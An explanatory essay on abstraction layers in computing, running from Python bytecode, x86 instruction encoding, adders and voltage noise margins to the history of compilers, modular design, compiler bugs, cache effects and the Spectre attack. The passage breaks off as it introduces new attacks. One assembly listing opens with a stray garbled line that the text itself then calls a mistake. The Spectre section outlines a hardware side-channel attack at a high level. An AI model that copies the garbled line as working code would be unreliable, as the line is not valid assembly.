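# Layers of abstraction in computing and how well people understand the machine below their programming language

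## How one line of code becomes voltages

A programming language lets a person give a computer instructions without describing what happens inside the machine. Programmers have long disagreed about how much that person should know about the inside. Millions of people write useful software without knowing how a transistor behaves. But many programs have given wrong sums, run far too slowly or let attackers in because something underneath the language worked differently than the author assumed.

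An abstraction layer is a level of a computer system that people can use through its stated behaviour, without knowing how the level below produces it. This stated behaviour is the layer's contract, which the level above relies on. The rules of a programming language are a contract, and so is the list of operations in a processor's manual. Anything the contract leaves out is hidden from the layer's users, and the people who build the layer are free to change it.

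A very small program is enough to show where each contract stops. This one adds two whole numbers, 7 and 1.

### The line in Python and in C

In Python, a language popular with beginners and scientists, the program is:

```
a = 7
b = 1
c = a + b
```

In C, an older language that operating systems still rely on, it looks almost the same:

```
int a = 7;
int b = 1;
int c = a + b;
```

Both languages guarantee that `c` will hold 8 after the last line, but the code doesn't show where the three values are stored or how the machine computes the third from the other two. A Python integer can grow as large as memory allows, while a C `int` has a fixed range, which on nearly all current computers is −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.

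Two kinds of program can bring such text closer to the machine. A compiler translates source code into a lower-level language, usually machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions itself, one after another. People often call Python an interpreted language, which *An introduction to Python bytecode* describes as only partly correct, because Python uses both methods. CPython, the standard version of Python, first compiles the source into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for a machine that exists only as software. Then it interprets the bytecode. Inside a function, the line `c = a + b` becomes four instructions, which *Bytecode Instructions* lists in this order:

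```
LOAD_FAST   a
LOAD_FAST   b
BINARY_OP   +
STORE_FAST  c
```

CPython's *The bytecode interpreter* describes the software machine that runs them as a stack machine, meaning that its instructions put values on top of a pile and take them off. The two `LOAD_FAST` instructions put 7 and then 1 on the pile. According to the Python documentation's *dis* page, `BINARY_OP` takes the top value off as the right-hand operand and the next one as the left-hand operand, then puts the result back. The order doesn't matter for addition, but it would for subtraction. `STORE_FAST` takes the 8 off and stores it in `c`.

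Python guarantees hardly any of this process. Its documentation calls bytecode an implementation detail and doesn't promise that an instruction will survive from one version to the next. For example, a sample listing in the documentation for version 3.14 has `LOAD_FAST_BORROW` where an earlier edition has `LOAD_FAST`. Since version 3.11, the interpreter has also rewritten bytecode while the program runs, replacing general instructions with ones suited to the types of data it repeatedly handles. In *PEP 659*, the design document for that change, Shannon (2021) argued that virtual machines for languages like Python must do this to perform well. Programmers don't need to know about any of this to get the correct result, 8.

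CPython stores each integer as a sequence of digits, much as people do on paper, so that integers can grow without limit, but its digits can be far larger than 9. *Python internals* describes a shortcut for integers between −2<sup>30</sup> and 2<sup>30</sup>, which fit in a single digit and which CPython can treat as ordinary 32-bit numbers where possible. CPython uses this shortcut for 7 and 1. CPython is itself a compiled C program, and the processor eventually adds the two numbers with a single machine instruction, along with many others that fetch the operands, check their types and package the result.

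The C program gets there more directly. A compiler working without optimisation typically turns the line into four machine instructions. Here they are in assembly language, the human-readable notation for machine code, with variable names standing in for memory addresses:

```
mov eax-side values:
mov edx, [a]
mov eax, [b]
add eax, edx
mov [c], eax
```

The top line of that listing is a mistake, and the four instructions start at `mov edx, [a]`. `eax` and `edx` are registers, storage slots inside the processor that hold 32 bits each. The instructions copy 7 into `edx` and 1 into `eax`, add them, and copy the sum to memory.

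With optimisation switched on, the same compiler will usually determine that `a` and `b` can only be 7 and 1, calculate the 8 in advance, and emit no addition instruction. The C standard allows this because it specifies the value of `c` but lets the compiler choose how to compute it.

### Two bytes and a processor

`add eax, edx` is an instruction in x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and many servers. An instruction set is the list of operations that a processor must support, and it is the lowest layer most software can address. Intel's *Instruction Set Reference, A-M* defines `ADD` as adding the source operand to the destination operand and storing the result in the destination, so `eax` then holds 8 and `edx` still holds 7. The processor also sets two single-bit flags, which record whether the result overflowed as an unsigned or as a signed number.

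In memory the instruction is two bytes, 01 D0 in hexadecimal. c9x.me's *x86 Instruction Set Reference* lists fourteen forms of `ADD`, and the byte 01 selects the form that adds a register to another register or to a memory location. The second byte identifies the operands. D0 is 11010000 in binary, which splits into three fields:

- 11 means that both operands are registers.
- 010 is the code for `edx`, the source.
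- 000 is the code for `eax`, the destination.

The row for opcode 03 in the same reference lists the source and destination the other way round, so the bytes 03 C2 would do the same job. Whoever writes the assembler, the program that turns assembly language into bytes, chooses which encoding to use.

When the processor reaches these bytes, a decoding circuit turns them into electrical control signals. The signals connect the two registers to an adding circuit and send its output back to `eax`. The instruction set hides how the designers arranged these circuits and the caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Chips from rival manufacturers can therefore run the same program even though their internal designs are quite different.

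### Adding with gates

The adding circuit consists of logic gates, small circuits whose output bit depends in a fixed way on their input bits. An AND gate puts out 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when the two differ. A full adder combines a few of them to handle one column of a binary sum. It takes one bit from each number plus a carry from the column to the right. The University of Washington's *Adders* gives its two formulas, which in words are:

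sum = a XOR b XOR carry-in

carry-out = (a AND b) OR (a AND carry-in) OR (b AND carry-in)

A full adder's sum bit is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and its carry bit is 1 when at least two are. Three input bits have eight possible combinations, so a table of eight rows fully specifies the adder's outputs.

Four full adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next, can add four-bit numbers. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 1 is 0001. Working from the right, as on paper:

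| Column | a | b | carry-in | sum | carry-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the sum column is 1000, which is 8.

The circuit takes time to reach the answer because each column has to wait for the carry from its neighbour. If all the carries start at 0, the four outputs first read 0110, which is 6, then pass through 4 and 0 before settling on 8. A gate delay is the time one gate takes to respond, and by the University of Washington count, the last sum bit is ready after seven of them. The same design stretched to the 32 columns of `eax` would need 63. A carry-lookahead adder uses more gates to work out the carries in parallel, and finishes the four-bit sum in four gate delays. Both designs give software the same answer, provided that the processor waits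 long enough before it uses the output.

When a sum needs more columns than the adder has, the sum bits alone give the wrong answer, however long you wait. MSOE's *Ripple Carry Adder*, a set of engineering school slides, works through 1111 + 1001, or 15 + 9. The four sum bits come out as 1000, which is 8, and a carry worth 16 leaves the left-hand end.

A 32-bit register has the same problem with larger numbers. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in `eax` produces bits that, read as a signed number, mean −2,147,483,648. Python programmers never see this, since CPython moves to a second digit. C programmers can, and the C standard places no requirement on what a program does after such an overflow. The register's limit therefore leaks through C but not through Python. A leak is a case in which the hidden layer affects results, speed or security, so that the user of the layer above has to know about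 it.

### Why noisy voltages behave as exact bits

Real wires carry voltages rather than the 0s and 1s described so far, and these voltages vary continuously and never quite match the value an engineer intended. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* describes what happens when a designer ignores this. In its example, a system represents each point of a picture by a voltage, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white, and sends the picture through a chain of blocks that either copy or invert the voltage. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred. Each block adds a small error that later blocks can't remove, because the wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture, so longer chains produce worse results.

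To solve this problem, engineers let voltages represent only two values, 0 and 1. They leave a forbidden zone between the low and high voltage ranges because telling which side of a single threshold a voltage falls on is slow and expensive when the voltage is close to it. A circuit may respond in any way to a voltage in the forbidden zone. This zone alone is not enough to protect against noise. If a gate sends a 0 at the very top of the permitted range, a little noise on the wire could push the voltage into the forbidden zone before it reaches the next gate.

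What finally works is a stricter rule for outputs than for inputs. Microchip's *3.3V LVTTL* gives the figures for a common family of 3.3-volt circuits:

| | Output must be | Input must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.4 V | up to 0.8 V |
| 1 | at least 2.4 V | from 2.0 V |

Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 V, the highest voltage allowed for a 0 output, and the wire adds 0.3 V of noise. The next gate receives 0.7 V, which still counts as a 0 because it is below 0.8 V. If that gate's job is to pass the bit on, it must output a new 0 at 0.4 V or less, which removes the noise. The 0.4 V gap between the output and input limits, which is the same for a 0 and a 1, is called the noise margin. Because every gate restores the signal in this way, errors do not build up along the chain as they did in the picture. Other logic families use different voltages, and Texas Instruments' *Comparison of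 Switching Standards* covers supplies from 5 V down to 0.8 V.

To clean up a signal, a gate needs a component that amplifies, which in modern chips is the transistor. When the input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, a change of 1.2 V, the output must rise from 0.4 V or less to 2.4 V or more, a change of at least 2 V. Somewhere in that range, a small change in the input must produce a larger change in the output. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that resistors, capacitors and inductors alone cannot make a digital gate, because they respond in proportion to their input.

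The Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Digital Abstraction* course notes also call these rules a contract, under which valid inputs produce valid outputs within a stated time. The contract hides the exact voltage, the chip's temperature and small manufacturing differences. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that if every part meets the contract, and the parts connect output to input without loops, the whole circuit meets it too, whatever its size. Engineers can therefore build a full adder from gates, and a 32-bit adder from full adders, without measuring the voltages again. However, noise larger than the margin can turn a 0 into a 1, and the voltage rules provide no way to detect the error.

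### Testing what a person believes

Few people keep this whole account in mind. Instead, they use a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works, to predict what it will do. Nobody can inspect this picture directly, but its predictions can be tested by asking a person what a program will do, then running the program and comparing the answer with what it does.

Asking people to predict a program's output exposes a misconception only if the misconception leads them to a wrong prediction. Almost everyone will predict that 7 + 1 gives 8, including someone who wrongly believes that Python feeds each line straight to the processor. With 2,147,483,647 + 1, a person who thinks of a Python integer as a 32-bit register will expect a negative number or an error message, but Python will print 2147483648. A person who expects C's `int` to grow in the same way will make the opposite mistake.

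Correctly predicting what a program will do is weak evidence that a programmer's mental model of the machine is correct. A wrong model may do no harm for years if the programmer never meets a case that exposes it. A model also doesn't have to describe real hardware to be useful. Some teachers prefer a notional machine, an idealised computer implied by the language.

### A language model on the same layers

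A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs on these layers like any other software. Programmers write its code in ordinary languages, often Python on top of compiled libraries. When it runs, it mostly multiplies and adds very large tables of numbers in floating point, the standard way computers approximate real numbers with a fixed number of bits. The chips that do this arithmetic have their own instruction sets, adders and voltage thresholds.

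However, a person reading the code can learn little about how the model will behave, because that depends on the weights, billions of numbers that the code multiplies and adds. Nobody wrote these numbers by hand. A training program started from roughly random values and adjusted them repeatedly, first to make the model better at predicting how existing text continues, and later to make its answers more useful.

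A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "7 + 1 =" it might give "8" a probability of 0.98 and spread the remainder over thousands of alternatives. The surrounding program then picks one token, often by sampling, a random draw in which more likely tokens are chosen more often. It adds that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, though an operator can set the program to take the most likely token every time.

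A model that answers "8" this way performs billions of additions, and none of them has to be 7 + 1. The adder's specification guarantees the result of each addition but not the model's answer, and users have no manual for the weights where they could look up the answer in advance.

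## The view that programmers can safely ignore the machine

A programmer can rely on a processor's adder without knowing how its gates work. Some people extend this to the whole machine and think that a programmer who knows the rules of the language can leave the layers below to the people who build them.

Around 1950, few programmers believed they could ignore the machine. They wrote numeric instruction codes, often in octal (base 8, a compact form of binary), and kept track of memory addresses themselves. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had programmed the Harvard Mark I computer during the Second World War, wanted to automate this work. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) describes a system in which a mathematician picks operations from a catalogue, and a "compiling routine" fetches ready-made code for each one and joins the pieces into a program. To compute y = e<sup>−x²</sup>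 sin cx, the mathematician would list five steps, without using the computer's own instruction code: square x, raise e to minus the result, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the two answers. Hopper wrote that "the programmer may return to being a mathematician", and she expected programming with a good library to take hours rather than weeks.

Hopper's first compiler, A-0, was running by May 1952. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that it grew out of people's clerical mistakes. Programmers copied routines from one program into another and adjusted the addresses by hand. They made mistakes in addition and in copying, such as turning a B into a 13. A computer could add and copy without these mistakes, so if someone had already checked the library routines and the compiler, the programmer could make only mistakes in logic.

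Colleagues told Grace Hopper that computers could only do arithmetic and that efficient programs had to be written in octal. She took 200 copies of her 1952 paper to a conference in Pittsburgh and carried about 100 of them home.

### Fortran against hand-written code

The sceptics had evidence for their doubts about speed. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled that the early "automatic programming" systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Most of the running time went on floating-point arithmetic, which the machines of the day could do only through long subroutines, so the systems' other inefficiencies were hardly noticeable. IBM's next scientific computer, the 704, had floating-point arithmetic built in and did it about ten times faster, which would make a compiler's inefficiencies much more noticeable. Backus led the IBM team that wrote Fortran,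 a language of algebraic formulas for the 704, and he believed programmers might well reject it if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

IBM had a financial reason to develop Fortran. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as the computer did, and programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of running it. In a November 1954 report, the team promised that Fortran programs would run in about the same time as "laboriously hand coded" ones, and said that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later said that the promise about speed was based more on faith than on knowledge, and most customers didn't believe the claims about efficiency. The team kept telling customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months until they finished it in April 1957, over two years after the report. The compiler took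 about 18 person-years to build and contained about 25,000 instructions (Backus 1958, in *Automatic Programming*).

Much of that effort went into tricks that hand coders already knew. When a program works through a table of numbers stored column by column, the obvious way to find the number in row I and column J is to multiply J by the length of a column and add the rest of the address, every time. A good programmer would instead add a constant to the previous address, which is much faster but only works if I and J change in regular steps. The compiler had to find the places where this shortcut was safe. It also had to fit each program into the 704's three index registers, which hold positions in such tables. It first produced code for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers, then simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and assigned the three real registers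 accordingly. The output surprised even the team, with some jumps that matched no statement in the source and formulas rearranged in ways they wouldn't have thought of.

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, described one job from start to finish. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and the IBM 704 compiled them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong. By studying them, the programmer found the mistake in a Fortran statement without looking at the contents of memory. He estimated that a hand-coded version might have taken three days to write and would not have run noticeably faster. Nobody wrote that version to test his estimate, and the team admitted that an example chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure of the system.

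The 1958 evidence is better. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much in Fortran as in symbolic machine code. Backus also reported that Fortran programs ran at about the speed of hand-coded ones, but gave no timings. Perhaps the most convincing evidence is how much Fortran was used by people who paid for machine time and had good reason to care about speed. In a survey of 26 installations that April, a year after its release, over half used it for more than half of their problems.

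Even so, Fortran programmers couldn't entirely ignore the machine. Squaring a number with the exponent 2.0 instead of 2 made the program call a slower routine. The 1954 report told users where to put parentheses so that the compiled program wouldn't calculate the same product twice. The designers also banned most formulas that mixed whole numbers with floating-point ones, because they thought users should be aware of the extra code for the conversion. Backus came to think that such languages hid too little. He complained that they "constantly keep our noses pressed in the dirt of address computation" when programmers should be thinking about the result as a whole.

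### Hiding one part of a program from another

Fortran hid the processor from the programmer. The software engineer David Parnas wanted the parts of a large program to hide their details from each other too, so that the people who wrote one part didn't need to know about the rest. He made the case in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a small indexing program as an example. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "logic gates add" would also appear as "gates add logic" and "add logic gates", so a reader could look it up under any of its words.

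Most programmers of the time would have written one module to read the lines, one to make the shifts, one to sort them, one to print them, and a fifth to run the others in order. These modules all share tables in memory, so the programmers writing them must first agree on the exact layout of the tables, including that each memory word holds four characters.

In the alternative design, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules get a character by calling `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. The shift module provides a similar function for the shifted lines, whether it stores them all or computes each character on request. The sorting module provides a function that returns the shift in a given alphabetical position.

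Parnas then listed five decisions that someone might want to change later:

| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite, one module per step | Modules to rewrite, hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every module | Line storage |
| Making an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting and output | Shifting |
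| Sorting everything in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

Parnas's rule was to start from the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one in its own module. He found that he had broken this rule himself. His description of the shift module specified the order of the shifts, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. He called this a design error.

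Anyone can check the table by reading the two designs, but it is based on a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and Parnas chose the list of changes. A change to the contract itself would still affect other modules. If the lines had to contain pictures as well as characters, for instance, `CHAR` would no longer be enough, and every module that used it would have to change. Parnas also claimed that the second design is easier to understand, but he acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement.

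He also saw that the second design would run more slowly, because it constantly calls small functions and each call takes time. His remedy was a tool that let people write the functions separately but copied their code to wherever the program needed it. Optimising compilers now do this routinely. The two designs might even produce identical running programs, since the boundaries between modules are there for the people who write and change the code.

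### Testing one level at a time

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied the idea to a whole operating system, which he and a small group built in Eindhoven. *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (Dijkstra, 1968) describes it as a stack of levels. Level 0 shares the processor among the running programs and handles interruptions from a clock. Nothing above it depends on how many processors there are. Level 1 moves data between the main memory and a magnetic drum, so higher levels can ask for data by name without knowing where it is. Level 2 handles the operator's keyboard and printer, and level 3 handles the other devices. Users' programs run on level 4.

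The group tested each level thoroughly before adding the next. By the time they reached level 1, the clock was "so immaterial that one of the testers indeed forgot its existence", although it was constantly interrupting the machine. Testing levels separately takes far fewer tests than testing them together. If the clock code and the drum code each have 100 relevant situations, testing them separately takes 200 tests, while testing every combination takes 10,000. Dijkstra reported only trivial coding errors, about one in every 500 instructions. He promised a flawless system before he had finished testing it, and industrial programmers told him the method worked only because the project was small.

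He thought that the people who build or test a level have to understand how it works so that people working at higher levels don't have to. He argued that a tester who treats a mechanism as a black box can't tell which cases are worth testing.

In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra justified working this way on the grounds that human brainpower is the scarcest resource in programming. The purpose of abstraction, he said, is "to create a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". By that standard Fortran had failed, because its users still thought about their programs in terms of one implementation and pored over printouts of raw memory.

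### The argument and its weak premise

The general argument behind all this work is that a programmer can establish that a program gives the right answer by reasoning carefully from the rules of the language alone. The conclusion then holds on any machine where the compiler and everything beneath it follow those rules, including machines nobody has built yet. Facts about registers and adders can't make the conclusion more certain, and learning them takes attention away from the problem. Relying on such details can also cause harm, since a tool that depended on finding `LOAD_FAST` in Python's bytecode could have broken when the bytecode changed.

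The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to what the language's rules define, and the rules of Python and C don't specify how long an addition takes. It also depends on the compiler always following the rules.

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing whether C compilers translate programs correctly. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation settings, then ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If two versions of the same program print different answers, at least one was compiled incorrectly. This method works only when the C standard allows a single answer, so they designed Csmith to avoid undefined behaviour, where the standard places no requirement on the compiler, and unspecified behaviour,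 where the standard lets the compiler choose.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A crash during compilation is a nuisance, but the programmer knows about it. Silent wrong code is far worse for the view that programmers can safely ignore the machine, because a programmer who has followed every rule still gets a wrong answer with no warning.

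Compilers sometimes translate correct programs incorrectly. How often this happens in ordinary work is harder to tell, because Csmith generates convoluted programs that no person would write, and the number of bugs it finds doesn't measure how often programmers encounter them. Millions of people compile code every day, and most never knowingly encounter such a bug. A programmer who gets a strange result should still suspect their own code long before the compiler.

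### A compiler with a proof

Testing can't settle the matter. It can reveal bugs, as Dijkstra put it, but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", and he wanted programmers to prove their programs correct instead. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, did this for a C compiler called CompCert. They wrote its proof in Rocq (known until 2025 as Coq), a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The central theorem is roughly this:

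If CompCert translates a C program with no undefined behaviour into assembly, the assembly program can observably do only what the rules of C allow the source program to do.

Observable behaviour here means what the program reads and writes, in order, and whether it ever stops. The theorem uses the word "allow" because C leaves some choices open. In `f() + g()`, for example, the compiler may call either function first. CompCert translates a program in many small steps, through a series of intermediate languages, and the proof shows that each step preserves behaviour. Chaining these results gives the theorem.

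The Csmith team also tested CompCert. They found wrong-code bugs in an early version, all in the front end, which reads and interprets the C text. The proof didn't yet cover that part. In one case CompCert compared two numbers using the wrong rule for signs. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. The team found no wrong-code bugs in the development version of early 2011 after about six processor-years of testing. CompCert's proof covered its optimising stages, where the team had found bugs in every other compiler they tested.

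In another fault, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the space allotted to it. The proof was correct but didn't rule this out, because it relied on a formal description of the processor that left out the limit. The assembler caught the error.

CompCert's users still have to trust the descriptions of C and of the processor, as well as the assembler, the linker that joins compiled files, and the chip. CompCert also preserves any bugs in the source program. The theorem doesn't cover running time or memory, and a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it. CompCert does compile real software, but it performs fewer optimisations than the mainstream compilers GCC and LLVM, and its output is usually slower.

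GCC and LLVM, which compile most of the world's C code, have no such proof in 2026. Their developers rely on large collections of tests, on newer generators of random test programs, and on tools such as Alive2, which checks whether an LLVM optimisation preserves the meaning of a particular piece of code. Bugs keep appearing because developers keep changing the compilers to support new language features and new chips. In 2025 a fault in a compiler for Google's AI chips altered some answers from the language model Claude.

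Someone who wants to ignore the machine can still guard against a faulty compiler by compiling a program twice, with optimisation on and then off, and comparing the results. This is a small-scale version of Csmith's method, and it takes no knowledge of registers or instructions. If the results differ, the most likely cause is still undefined behaviour in the program itself. If the compiler is at fault, somebody may have to read the assembly code to find out why, but one person can do this for many programmers.

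## The view that programmers must know the layer below

A specialist can track down a compiler bug only if somebody first suspects the compiler. A programmer who knows nothing beneath the language may never suspect it, so some people conclude that every programmer should know at least one layer below the language. Joel Spolsky, a software developer, made the best-known case for this in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky".

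Spolsky's main example is TCP, a set of rules computers use to exchange web pages and email. TCP runs on top of IP, which sends data across the internet in small packets that can be lost, damaged or delivered out of order. TCP numbers the data, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived undamaged, and the sender transmits the rest again. A program that uses TCP therefore receives the bytes in order. But Spolsky points out that resending can't help if the network cable is cut. On an overloaded network, the data still arrives, but very slowly, and a programmer who doesn't know about packets can't explain the delay.

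He also used databases as an example. In SQL, the usual language for querying them, people describe the data they want and the database determines how to find it. Some databases were far faster when a query included the conditions a = b, b = c and a = c than when it left out the last one, even though the first two imply it.

Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". A tool that writes code saves typing, but its users still have to learn what the code does so they can deal with failures. He thought becoming a proficient programmer was getting harder as tools improved, because each new layer added something to learn and the old layers still leaked. His evidence was a few examples and his own experience training programmers. He didn't estimate how often abstractions leak or compare the time lost to leaks with the time abstractions save.

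The law is also very hard to refute. A defender can dismiss an abstraction that never leaks as trivial, and one that leaks once in a billion uses still leaks "to some degree". Ediger (2022), in *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated*, replied that some abstractions are "completely watertight in the ways that matter", including processors and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. This reply is hard to refute too, since anyone can say that a particular leak didn't matter. CompCert's proof covers what a program does but not how long it takes, which matters a lot to some users.

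Both claims become testable once someone specifies the layer, the property and the user. For example, a processor's adder almost never gives a Python programmer a wrong sum, but memory speed often affects how long a C programmer's code takes to run. In this form the law is no longer universal, but it helps people find leaks, because most leaks involve something the contract leaves out, which for most languages includes speed. Niklaus Wirth, who designed Pascal, complained in 1974 that many programs performed poorly because languages hid "what is going on".

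### Reading an array the slow way

This C program adds 1 to every number in a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

```
for (i = 0; i < 4096; i++)
    for (j = 0; j < 4096; j++)
        a[i][j] = a[i][j] + 1;
```

The code works along each row in turn. Swapping its first two lines makes it work down each column instead. Both versions produce the same table, and the rules of C give no reason to expect either one to be faster.

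The difference comes from the processor's small, fast caches. Mississippi State University's *Hardware and Data Layout* gives typical waits of about 4 clock cycles for data in the smallest cache and about 200 for data in main memory. When a program reads a number that isn't in a cache, the hardware fetches the whole 64-byte block containing it, called a cache line. A double-precision number takes 8 bytes, so each line holds eight of them.

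C stores a table row by row. A program that works along the rows fetches a cache line, uses all eight numbers in it and moves on to the next. The table has 16,777,216 numbers, so this takes 2,097,152 fetches. The processor also detects the steady pattern and starts fetching lines before the program needs them.

The next number down a column is 32,768 bytes away, in a different line, so the program uses only one of the eight numbers in each line before moving to the next. One column touches 4,096 lines, but the smallest cache, typically 32 kilobytes, has room for only 512. By the start of the next column, the cache has discarded the lines it needs, so the program must fetch them again. The whole pass takes up to 16,777,216 fetches, eight times as many as going along the rows. Larger caches further from the processor may still hold some of the lines, so the number of fetches from main memory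 depends on the machine.

IIT Madras lecture slides report that 64 passes down the columns of a table of exactly this size took 15.5 seconds. The same number of additions on a 32 by 32 table, which fits in the smallest cache, took 0.33 seconds. Pomona College's *Optimization with Caches* (2026) compares rows with columns directly. Copying a table of 2,048 by 2,048 integers took 4.3 milliseconds along the rows and 81.8 down the columns, 19 times as long. The penalty varies a lot. On the machine described in Random Bits' *Row Major v.s Column Major* (2025), columns were only three times slower.

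Programmers who know that columns are slower don't always know why. Brandy (2009) wrote in *Computational performance* that every programmer should know which order is faster. Someone asked about this on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and at first accepted the answer that rows need less arithmetic to find the next address. Brandy tested this on 4,096 by 4,096 tables of single-precision numbers, which take 4 bytes each. Without optimisation, the columns took about 13 times as long as the rows, although the instructions doing the work were the same in both versions. Optimisation halved the time for rows but didn't change the time for columns. He then wrote a version that still went down the table but used all 16 numbers in each cache line before moving on. This cut the time from 15.8 seconds to 1.5, which is hard to explain unless the cache was the cause.

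The mistaken answer led to the right choice of loop, so it would have done no harm in ordinary C. It would have been less help in Fortran, which stores tables column by column, so that the other loop is the right choice. The two versions ran the same instructions and differed only in the order of the addresses, so the cause was in a layer beneath the instruction set, and knowing assembly language wouldn't have been enough to explain it.

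### C and the 1970s minicomputer

People often recommend C to programmers who want to understand the machine. David Chisnall, who worked on C compilers, argued in *C Is Not a Low-Level Language* (2018) that C no longer shows them how the machine works. He wrote that C did fit the PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The PDP-11 carried out one instruction after another, its memory was a single flat row of cells, and each C expression became one or two instructions.

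A modern processor keeps up this appearance while working very differently inside. Chisnall gives the example of an Intel chip that could have up to 180 instructions in progress at once. C code typically reaches a branch, a point where the program can go one way or another, about every seven instructions. To keep 180 instructions in progress, the processor has to guess the outcomes of about 25 branches in advance.

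Even the name `eax` doesn't refer to one fixed physical register. The chip has many more physical registers than its instruction set has names for, and it keeps reassigning the names so that unrelated instructions don't have to wait for each other. Chisnall counted the circuit that does this among the largest users of space and power in a fast processor core. Compilers have grown complicated too. Clang and LLVM contain almost 200,000 lines of code that analyse and transform programs to make C run fast.

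He suggested that a processor designed only for speed would run many threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once and have a much simpler memory system. He admitted that it would probably fail commercially because existing C code would run badly on it.

Chisnall's critics disputed how much of this was C's fault. Yodaiken (2021), in *your computer is a fast pdp 11 and more on c*, pointed out that the CDC 6600, a 1964 computer intended for Fortran, overlapped its instructions years before C existed. Graphics processors, which Chisnall praised for doing without this machinery, mostly run programs written in dialects of C. Yodaiken's historical argument is the stronger one. Any language in which people write one step after another gives chip designers a reason to overlap the steps, and many useful programs are hard to write any other way.

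Chisnall's point about programmers still holds. Someone who learns C to see the real machine learns another abstraction, one that suggests a machine without caches or speculative execution. Steve Johnson, who wrote an early portable C compiler, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same facts. In *PDP-11 legacy, C, and modern architectures* (2018), he argued that C isn't high-level enough. In a language such as MATLAB, a programmer can multiply two matrices without specifying the order of the steps, so the layers below can compute many entries at once. On this view, programmers would often do better to leave such details to the layers below than to learn more about the machine.

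### Data that escapes through timing

The guessing that Chisnall described also caused a leak that, unlike slowness, gave programmers no sign that something was wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program could use this leak to read another's secrets.

When a branch depends on a value that has to come from main memory, the processor may have to wait several hundred cycles to learn which path to take. So it saves the contents of its registers, guesses a path, and keeps executing. If the guess was wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path. Chip designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because they didn't change the program's results.

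But a wrong guess leaves traces in the cache. Suppose a program holds a table and checks that every position somebody asks for is inside it. An attack on this program goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, and the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker asks for a position outside the table. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is stored there, which may be part of a password.
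3. Still running ahead, the processor uses that value to choose an address in a second table and loads the cache line there.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but the line stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long different lines take to read. The fast one shows which address the processor chose, and so what the secret value was.

Throughout the attack, the processor follows the instruction set's specification, which covers the values that end up in registers and memory but not how long a read takes. The victim's program also has no bug by the rules of its language, and a compiler as reliable as CompCert could translate it perfectly without removing the danger. Careful reasoning from the language's rules can therefore establish that a program gives the right answer, but not that it keeps its data secret.

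Kocher and colleagues made the attack work on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and showed that JavaScript code in a web page could read the memory of the browser running it. They thought a proper solution would need new instruction sets that specify what a processor may reveal.

Eight years of fixes have made such attacks harder but have not ended them. Software can use a fence, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead at that point. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting fences everywhere adds about 300% to the running time of a standard set of test programs. A subtler method, in which the compiler inserts code that blanks out values after a wrong guess, adds about 150%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to protect only the code they think is at risk, and they can misjudge which code that is.

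New attacks kept appearing in 2026:

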